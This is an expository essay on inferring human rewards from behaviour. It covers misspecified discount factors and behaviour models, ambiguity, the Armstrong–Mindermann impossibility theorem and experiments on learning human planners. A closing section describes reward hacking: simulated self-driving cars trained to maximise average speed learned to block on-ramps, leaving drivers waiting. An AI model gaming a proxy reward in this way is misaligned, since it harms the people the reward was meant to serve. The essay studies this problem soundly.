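Worst-case planning and well-chosen questions can protect a person only while their true reward remains in the feasible set. Ambiguity alone does not remove it, because under a correct behaviour model the true reward fits the data, however many other rewards also fit. But a false behaviour model can exclude the true reward, and a learner that plans for the worst case will then plan over a set that does not contain it.

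Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.7 can have a snack worth 1 now or a meal worth 2 in three steps. The meal's discounted value is 2 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.69, so the person takes the snack. A learner knows the snack's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It infers that the meal's value x satisfies 0.95³x < 1, so x must be less than about 1.17, which rules out the true value of 2. With the correct discount factor, it would have inferred only that x is less than about 2.92, a looser bound that allows the true value.

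More data of the same kind makes the learner more confident without making it right. The person would wait one step for the meal, since 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, but not two, since 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. From these choices the mistaken learner infers that x lies between 1.05 and 1.11, while a learner with the correct discount factor would put x between 1.43 and 2.04. The mistaken learner could watch the person choose between this snack and this meal at every possible delay without seeing a choice that contradicts its model.

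An assistant then has to choose between giving the person the meal at once and giving them something else worth 1.5 at once. If it relies on the mistaken range, it chooses the other option and the person loses 0.5. It also calculates that its largest possible loss is zero, so it has no reason to ask the person. The learner could detect the mistake only if its data included the person making a choice like this themselves. They would take the meal, and no value of x would then fit all their choices.

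### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

The informal argument for this view comes from a post on misspecification in the *Value Learning* series. Like Christiano's essay, it warns that a model can predict a person's actions well and still get their values badly wrong.

In the post's example of procrastination, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working has a reward of −1, waiting has a reward of 0, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day. A fully rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last. In a simulation, a learner that assumed optimal choice with some random noise assigned a very high probability, after six days, to Alice not caring enough about the paper to write it. When she finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the reward only returned to about where it had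 started. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring enough.

Missing information causes similar errors. If a woman drives across town to a shop because she doesn't know that a nearer branch has opened, a learner that assumes she knows about both will infer that she prefers the distant one. Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions. Someone who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about his values, but a learner that counts the blow as an action will treat it as a choice.

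Long-term plans are even harder to infer from behaviour. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Another learner correctly infers the goal but misjudges the timing, and predicts only 98. The first learner predicts better, but it would keep giving the person tedious work and would assign no value to a shortcut to the goal.

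Real data may be richer than this, since the way a person studies may show whether they are studying for an exam or for pleasure. But the learner has to interpret such details correctly, and the records often leave out later events that would help explain the behaviour. An internet company may have months of data on a student reading course notes and none on the exam or the job that followed.

The cases show that the error is possible and that ordinary accuracy tests can miss it. They don't show how large the error usually is, or whether a slightly better model of human behaviour would give a slightly better reward.

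### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate turned the question into one that has exact answers. Let f be the behaviour model that the learner assumes, and let g be the way the person really turns a reward into behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. The model f is robust to this error if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*, that is, if for all rewards

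f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂.

The model f must also give an acceptable answer when f is true, and the person must never do anything that f rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
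|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann-rational model does best because it also learns from a person's mistakes, and a false account of those mistakes can spoil this extra information without changing which action looks best. For example, if someone has coffee nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random from coffee, tea and juice, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality correctly infers that coffee is best but may wrongly infer that tea and juice are equally good. The optimal-choice model uses only which actions are best, so any error about them changes what it infers.

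Mistaking one noisy model for the other also leads to wrong inferences. In the earlier example with two doors, the maximum causal entropy person took the second door more often, although it was worse by 0.2. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the second door is better by about 0.49. Both models appear in the reassuring results on ambiguity, but the guarantee is lost if the learner assumes the wrong one.

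No model in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behaviour model that potential shaping or successor-state redistribution leaves unchanged, which covers most natural ones. They found the discount result surprising because researchers tend to pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Estimates of how people discount also vary widely.

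### How small an error can do damage

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the strict yes-or-no standard of exact equivalence with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The same is true if the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate had first guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results, which is false in the worst case.

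A version of the paper's example with a slippery floor shows where the 0.5 comes from. A person who tries to step right on this floor lands to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives these landings 1, 1 and 1, and another gives them −1, 2 and 2. The average is 1 under both, so the person behaves the same way whichever reward they have. On a floor with good grip, the step always lands directly to the right, which is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. With matching numbers for the other directions, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders on that floor. A learner that wrongly assumes good grip sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it gives the same answer. Because the two rewards are opposites on the floor it assumes, that answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

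The same argument applies to a wrong discount factor, with potential shaping in place of redistribution. Suppose a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to a destination for a reward of 0.5, or take a detour that gives a reward of 0 on the first leg and 1 on the second. The detour is worth 0.9, so the traveller takes it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain this choice with rewards of −90.1 and 100 for the two legs, because −90.1 + 0.91 × 100 = 0.9. With the traveller's real discount factor, the same rewards are worth −90.1 + 0.9 × 100 = −0.1. A machine that plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor therefore goes straight to the destination, with a regret of 0.4.

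These theorems support this view less than they first appear to, because they depend on the reward being ambiguous. The damage comes from pairs of rewards that fit the same behaviour under one discount factor or set of dynamics but differ under another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* acknowledges that limiting the possible rewards might remove such pairs, provided the true reward stays within the limits. If the second leg in the example can be worth at most 2, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.02, and the machine still takes it.

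The errors can also cancel out. If the machine plans with the learner's discount factor of 0.91 in the same environment, the detour is worth 0.9 again and the machine goes the right way. This holds more generally for a Boltzmann-rational person, because the learner picks its reward to reproduce the differences between the person's Q-values. As with ambiguity, harm arises when someone uses the reward in new conditions or corrects one of the assumptions behind it.

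Even when rewards are ordinary in size, a learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can badly misjudge distant ones, and the error grows with the delay. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.94 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 50 steps away. The distant reward must then be about 22, but a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer that it is about 13.

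*Quantifying the Sensitivity* also proves that no continuous behaviour model is robust to small changes in the observed behaviour. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the mistaken inference can have little effect on how good the chosen option is. With β = 1, a person for whom the first of two options is worth 0.01 more than the second takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person for whom it is worth 0.01 less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. The distance between the two rewards is the largest possible, but a person who gets the wrong option loses only 0.01. Excluding rewards with small values doesn't restore robustness, because shaping can make the values arbitrarily large even when the options are almost equally good.

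### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful answer to the same question. They measured the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ\* and the inferred ones θ̃.

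Their first theorem is as negative as any result in Skalse and Abate. When actions are continuous, for any data and any tolerance, the person's true behaviour can lie within that tolerance of the learner's model and make each observed action the person's most likely one, while the squared error of the learner's inference is still more than half the largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ sets whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The person follows the learner's model exactly unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are drawn a billion times more strongly to a tiny window around the one number the learner saw. If that number is high, the learner infers a high θ, but the best explanation is a θ near zero.

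Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall on precisely the actions in the data. Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made a person less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not bring them back to vanilla. With c as the strength of the curvature and D as the average divergence in the states the person visits,

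E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) D.

If the person takes one of two options 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, D is about 0.026. With c = 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.51, so the error is at most about 0.7. If the model predicts 75 per cent instead, D falls to 0.007 and the error is at most about 0.37. Halving the error in the predicted probabilities therefore roughly halves the largest possible error in the reward. Skalse hoped to find this proportionality but did not.

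For particular biases the guarantee can be too loose to use. Hong and colleagues bound D for a person who discounts at γ\* when the learner assumes γ̃ by

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, this comes to 33, over a thousand times the divergence in the example above.

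Their experiments gave much better results than that. The first set used three small grids in which a simulated person could head past lava traps to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a different direction, and the learner had to infer only the goal's value. In one version the person underestimated this chance, and in another they discounted future rewards too steeply. Small divergences led to small reward errors in all three grids.

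The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner again had to infer one number, the horizontal position of the pad, and the experiments covered three positions. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large error in that position.

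This is the most direct evidence against the view that misspecification is ruinous, but the tests were easy in some ways. The learner's models improved by mixing in the true policy, whereas a researcher revising a model of human behaviour doesn't know which changes will make it more accurate. Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the inferred reward rather than the loss from acting on it, because in some new environments even a tiny error would lead to a large loss.

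The main difference from Skalse and Abate is that Hong and colleagues consider fewer unknowns. They assume that the data identify the reward uniquely, since they regard ambiguity as a separate matter. If the position of a landing pad is the only unknown part of the reward, the candidate rewards cannot differ by shaping or redistribution, so the pairs of rewards behind the pessimistic theorems cannot arise. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* objects that a unique reward is rare in real problems, that Hong and colleagues leave open how often their concavity condition holds, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how similar two rewards are. Hong and colleagues give a navigation problem that violates the condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it.

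Other results are also mixed. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology and found large errors in the inferred reward when the model was wrong, and smaller ones as it improved. More recently, Villin and colleagues proved that a reward learned from several environments transfers about as well as the expert performs, provided that one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in all of them. This covers an expert who is slightly wrong about the goal or more erratic than the learner assumes, but not the person with the snack and the meal. Under a discount factor of 0.95, explaining that person's choices requires a value of about 1.1 when the meal is delayed and more than 1.5 when it is not.

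### A truer model leaves more rewards open

The obvious remedy for a false model is a more flexible one. The learner could allow any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 instead of fixing it at 0.95. The person's choices at delays of one and two steps then imply that the meal is worth between 1.01 and 4. This range includes the true value but is about five times as wide as the range from the correct discount factor.

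The table shows what happens when an assistant must choose either the meal or a known alternative, both available at once, and picks the one that minimises its largest possible regret.

| Assumed discount factor | Possible values of the meal | Regret if the alternative is worth 1.5 | Regret if the alternative is worth 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (false) | 1.05 to 1.11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 (true) | 1.43 to 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
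| 0.5 to 0.99 | 1.01 to 4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The flexible learner makes the right choice in the first case. In the second, it gives the person the meal because the meal might be worth 4, and the person loses 0.2. The learner with the false assumption gets the second case right by luck. The flexible learner's advantage is that it would calculate a possible loss of 1.19 from being wrong and could check with the person before acting.

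A more flexible model of human behaviour sometimes makes the data useless for the decision at hand. If the smoker in Christiano's problem could have a craving of any strength from 0 to 4, smoking could be anywhere from 1.8 worse to 2.2 better for him than abstaining, so an assistant that watches him smoke can no longer tell whether to fetch the cigarettes. Replacing exponential discounting with the more realistic hyperbolic discounting causes a similar problem, because even a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts may be unable to tell which policy is best under another discount rate. A learner that allows for any planner at all can rule out almost no reward functions.

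A more realistic model of human behaviour doesn't always make the reward more ambiguous. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Chan and colleagues that a learner which knows what kind of irrationality a person has can infer more about the reward from that person than from someone who chooses perfectly. Systematic biases, like noisy mistakes, can affect behaviour in ways that depend on the reward. However, the learner has to know the bias in advance, and a model with several adjustable biases loses some of the benefit.

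It is hard to say in general whether partial identifiability or misspecification is the larger problem, because researchers can trade one for the other by choosing how much to assume about human behaviour. For the same size of error, misspecification does more harm, since a learner with a false model underestimates its own uncertainty. When researchers have the choice, it is usually safer to accept more ambiguity and check whether the remaining rewards favour different actions.

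### Which problem matters where, and how to find out

When a skilled operator demonstrates a short task for a robot, a noisily optimal model of the operator is probably close to the truth, and discounting hardly matters. If conditions then change, ambiguity about the reward is the more likely obstacle. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, rewards learned in a single environment did worse than copied policies, even though the simulated experts had no biases for the learner to misread. Ambiguity is also the larger problem in states that demonstrators never enter, because even a perfect model of their decisions has no data there.

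If designers already know most of the reward and only a few numbers are missing, as in the landing game, little ambiguity remains and the main risk is a wrong behaviour model. Ambiguity and misspecification are both severe in the case that matters most for ambitious value learning, which is inferring what people want from their everyday decisions. These decisions involve long delays, incomplete knowledge and known biases. Skalse and Abate note that researchers can already detect differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. I expect misspecification to be the larger problem in this setting, because further observation may never correct a confident error about what someone wants from their life.

 

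Data from real people could settle much of this if researchers knew the people's rewards in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour as highly brittle when the model of behaviour is wrong, and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards. Researchers can use such data to fit a behaviour model or to learn the mapping from behaviour to reward directly.

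Some errors are easy to detect when the rewards are known. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between the snack and the meal many times, and the researchers know that the meal is worth 2. If the person's discount factor is 0.7, they choose the meal about 73 per cent of the time with no delay, 60 per cent with a one-step delay and just under 50 per cent with a two-step delay. A model with a discount factor of 0.95 would predict 73, 71 and 69 per cent. After a hundred choices at the longest delay, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 19 points would be easy to detect.

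Researchers could compare the two problems by paying people according to a fixed rule in a game and showing the learner only their choices. If the payment rule dropped out of the feasible set as choices accumulated, the behaviour model would be wrong. If the rule stayed in the set, but the rewards still in the set had different optimal actions in a new version of the game, the problem would be ambiguity. Repeating the test with simulated players who follow the assumed model would show how much loss comes from ambiguity alone.

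Paid games are an imperfect test of models of human behaviour because players may also care about finishing early or pleasing the experimenter, which would make the payment rule only part of their reward. A model that describes how people play for small sums over an hour also may not describe how they choose a career. Researchers can't check the model in the same way there, because nobody knows the true reward.

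## Whether values can be inferred when the human's way of deciding is unknown

If a learner assumes nothing about how a person turns a reward into actions, it cannot rule out any reward function, even if it knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### One policy, many explanations

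They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner has complete information about π and the environment, so it can already predict everything the person will do, and watching for longer would add no information.

Suppose a person always takes coffee when the choice is between coffee and tea.

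| How the person decides | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What an assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | −1 | Coffee |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | Any value | Any value | Whichever has the higher reward |

All three explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and the last one is enough to prove the theorem. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π can be paired with any reward function, so every reward function fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

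The perverse explanation, in which the person takes the worst option, generalises to any planner. For a planner p, define an opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Given the opposite reward −R, this planner produces the original behaviour, because −p(−R) = p(R). So whenever a planner and a reward fit the person's behaviour, their opposites fit it too.

To work out what this ignorance could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about agents that receive corrupted rewards. For any policy m that the machine follows,

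max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × [max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)],

where Reg is the regret. For every policy, in other words, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible in that environment. In the example the largest possible regret is 2, from bringing tea to someone for whom coffee is worth 1 and tea −1. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 if either of the first two explanations is true, which is exactly half. One that adopts the wrong explanation of the two and acts on it has a regret of 2.

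### Why the candidates are not equivalent

Potential shaping and successor-state redistribution leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but R and −R rank all policies in opposite orders. An agent optimising R would choose a different drink from one optimising −R, even in the same kitchen where the learner watched the person, with the same dynamics. Skalse's conclusion that the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless assumes a correct behaviour model, so it doesn't apply here.

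Observing the person in other environments may not help either. If the coffee runs out and the person takes tea over juice, the learner can conclude that they like tea better or that they are again choosing the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two. Copying an optimal expert produces no regret, but copying the person is no longer safe in the worst case, because they may always take the worst option.

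Even if we rule out the idea that people pursue the opposite of what they want, more ordinary explanations of the same behaviour can imply opposite rewards, as in a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose. Her reward for money under one explanation is exactly the negative of her reward under the other. According to *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, her behaviour constrains only the combination of her beliefs and preferences.

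An observer could normally tell what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she wants the same thing whether or not she knows them and that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

The split between planner and reward also matters for telling help from manipulation. Suppose an advert gets someone to buy a product they would otherwise have ignored. The purchase shows that they want the product if they are rational, but not if the advert exploited a weakness in how they decide. A machine that assumes the person is rational has a reason to show more such adverts.

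### Why simplicity does not choose the true explanation

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given computer language that outputs a description of an object. They argue that some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are almost as short as the shortest possible explanation.

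If a planner and a reward fit a person's policy, applying the planner to the reward gives that policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more instructions turn the policy back into a pair. For instance, the planner can ignore its input and output the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere. Or the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

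Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward takes 10,000 bits to describe, applying the planner to the reward takes 50 more, and building the zero-reward pair from the resulting policy takes another 100. The zero-reward pair then takes at most 10,150 bits. It predicts everything the person does but gives an assistant no reason to do one thing over another.

The argument also depends on the true explanation being longer than this. Armstrong and Mindermann support that claim only informally, because a formal definition of a reasonable explanation would probably solve the problem by itself. One of their examples is an experiment on anchoring bias, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that only predicts the payments needs just the amounts, but one that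 explains them correctly must also determine how much of each payment was a mistake. What people judge to be rational varies between cultures and individuals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the true explanation contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't.

The opposite of the true explanation doesn't depend on that claim. It has about the same complexity, because it adds only two minus signs.

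### Where one can challenge the simplicity argument

The informal step is the easiest to dispute. An explanation can be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people act by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might also plan towards goals. The zero-reward explanation would then have to contain that program, which would make it slightly longer. Showing that human values are complex is therefore not enough to show that a simpler explanation of the behaviour exists.

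The same reasoning seems to apply to physics. A "law" that produces the whole history of the universe from an empty starting state can be almost as short as the shortest real theory, yet physicists find simplicity useful. The comparison is imperfect, because both theories predict the same history, while a machine that helps people must identify which part of the explanation is the reward.

Small differences in length can also matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. An explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If reversing the signs always added 20 bits to the true explanation, the prior would strongly favor the true explanation over the reversed one. But the true explanation might be the longer of the two, for example in a language that describes penalties more easily than rewards.

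An explanation's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if converting any pair that fits the behavior into one of their problem cases adds at most a few bits. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, but the definition assumes part of what the argument needs. Someone could design a language that writes the true explanation as a single "0", but they would already have to know that explanation.

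Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the zero-reward explanation, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude it either, because no reward is simpler than zero. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude it, but would still allow explanations that use one useless planner-reward pair in some states and another elsewhere.

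These objections weaken the claim that simplicity must fail, but they are no reason to expect it to succeed. They also don't affect the basic theorem, which doesn't depend on simplicity.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation of behaviour can establish, such as that people are roughly rational or that anchoring is an error. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

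The probability that a person with reward R behaves as observed is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this probability is undefined. Suppose the learner gives a 95 per cent chance to the planner that takes the best option and 5 per cent to the one that takes the worst, and considers R and −R equally likely. After seeing the person take coffee, it is 95 per cent sure that they like coffee. After a thousand more observations it is still 95 per cent sure, because both explanations predicted every one of them. The data determine which drink the person chooses, and the prior determines what the choice means.

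How much designers would have to assume is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner generalises correctly. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which language models have already been trained on in great quantities. Without the labels, these texts are only more behaviour to predict. The learner might treat a psychologist's paper on bias like a dishonest politician's speech, as something a person had a motive to produce.

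In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate with a few labels. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, while other biases, such as hindsight bias, are quite different from anchoring. The learner would make large errors wherever it had no labels, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories are unclear.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A man who smokes every evening may still approve when a friend hides his cigarettes. If his desires are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Inferring his values this way still requires the assumption that his desires are the same and a reason to trust his approval over his actions, but it may require fewer assumptions than using his actions alone.

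*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more substantial assumption, resource rationality, which treats many mistakes as the result of using limited time and computing power well. For example, a chess player who blunders with ten seconds left probably still wants to win, and a learner should give more weight to the moves the player made after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity, because it limits the kinds of errors a planner can make. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Like Christiano, they also objected that evolution's goals are not people's.

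### Learning the planner from examples

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of adding the missing assumptions. The study simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely their moves were to fail. Each kind had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without.

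A neural network served as the planner. It took a map and a reward function as input and produced a policy, and the learner could adjust either the network or the reward to match the demonstrations. In one method, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, trained the planner on those tasks and then inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000. The other method was given no rewards but assumed that the demonstrators were close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

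Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned.

| How the learner treated the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started near optimal and adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

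The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. That learner was better than the others at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls of the grid moved. For optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, against 63.6 per cent for the learner that started near optimal. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless on its own, because it had found a planner and a reward that predicted behaviour only in combination.

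Learning the planner helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For these demonstrators, learning it with known rewards yielded at least 98.5 per cent of the maximum reward, while assuming Boltzmann rationality yielded at most 77.3 per cent. But the network was only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact one, the result for optimal demonstrators rose from 86.9 to 98.1 per cent. They concluded that the accuracy lost by approximating the planner outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact planner yielded only 8.7 per cent with Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, which lowered its average to 71.9 per cent.

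Both methods also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah later told Daniel Filan in an interview that he couldn't define this assumption formally, because a single planner can always contain separate instructions for every environment. In practice he relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. Simplicity can therefore help once other assumptions have excluded the worst explanations, even if it is not enough alone.

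The method that uses known rewards also needs tasks in which researchers know what people want. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so are worth twice as much to someone who maximises expected utility. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated demonstrators on simple problems.

If learning the planner did work, some human mistakes could help reveal the reward. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, a 2021 paper, gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

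### How people understand one another

People often infer each other's motives and agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this consistent with their theorem, which applies to people too. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post in Shah's series, suggests giving AI systems such assumptions, for instance that regret is a sign of a mistake. A commenter there proposed that people understand others by using their own similar brains to simulate them, which would explain why people whose brains work very differently are harder to understand.

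This reply makes the problem look more tractable, since every human brain already contains a working solution, but a machine would have to extract it. Armstrong points out that the part of the brain that interprets other people may be entangled with the rest of the brain, so finding it would require the same kind of assumptions as inferring values does. Agreement between people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who share a bias may all fail to notice it.

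Another possible solution is to look at more than behaviour. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who could read the code would see whether Alice wanted money or Bob. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that, with help from neuroscience, we can similarly identify the judgements of better and worse in people's internal models.

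The theorem about policies doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because two programs that produce the same policy can differ internally. But the observer has to know what the parts of the program stand for, and a brain has no labelled variables. The observer also has to decide which parts count as the reward. A scan of the smoker might find both a craving and a wish to stop, but it wouldn't show whether either was a mistake.

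### If there is no true reward to find

These replies mostly assume that a learner could in principle discover the reward, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have a single reward function. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, which don't always share a common scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom.

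Someone facing this choice may find neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a small bonus to one, such as a free flight, should make the person prefer that option, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

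Armstrong's position is closer to theirs than the theorem might suggest. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, he compares attributing preferences to someone with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett wanted to predict the system, while Armstrong wants to find out what would satisfy the person. His later research programme, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), aims to build an adequate utility function from people's preferences, using assumptions and a method that the designers choose.

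If there is no true reward, no amount of data or neuroscience will remove all of the ambiguity, because some of it doesn't come from missing information. Regret also loses its exact meaning, since it measures a loss of true reward. A learner might correctly end up with several reward functions for the same person, such as one for freedom and one for security. If the person were choosing between countries, the learner could still reject any country that is worse than another by both functions, and leave the choice among the rest to the person.

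Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. A system could then help someone without first working out everything they want.

This would make partial identifiability of a person's reward less of an obstacle, but developers would still have to teach the system the standards, and examples can leave the standards ambiguous too, as they can with Christiano's concept of control. Even without a complete reward function, some explanations of behaviour are better than others. A person who pulls their hand away from a hot stove wants the pain to stop, and an assistant that concluded the opposite would harm them on any account of human values.

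## Whether optimising a learned reward creates its own distribution shift

Optimising a learned reward can cause distribution shift even if nothing in the outside world changes. Training changes what the policy does, and the data behind the reward may contain few examples of the new behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed seems a reasonable reward. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway while leaving drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good, so ordinary traffic had not shown that average speed could rise while journeys got longer.

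Some shift is unavoidable, because a policy can only improve on the behaviour in the data by behaving differently. The shift does harm only if the learned reward is wrong about the new behaviour, and it need not be wrong just because several rewards fit the data. A reward learned from unlimited data on a Boltzmann-rational person ranks even rare behaviour correctly. If the demonstrator is optimal, their behaviour is optimal under every reward that fits it, so the machine cannot gain reward by departing from it.

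With comparisons between answers, by contrast, nobody assumes that the answers in the data are the best available, and the purpose of training is to find better ones. If the data contain no answers of a certain kind, the learned reward for such answers can take any value, and training may move the policy towards them.

### A thousandth of the data

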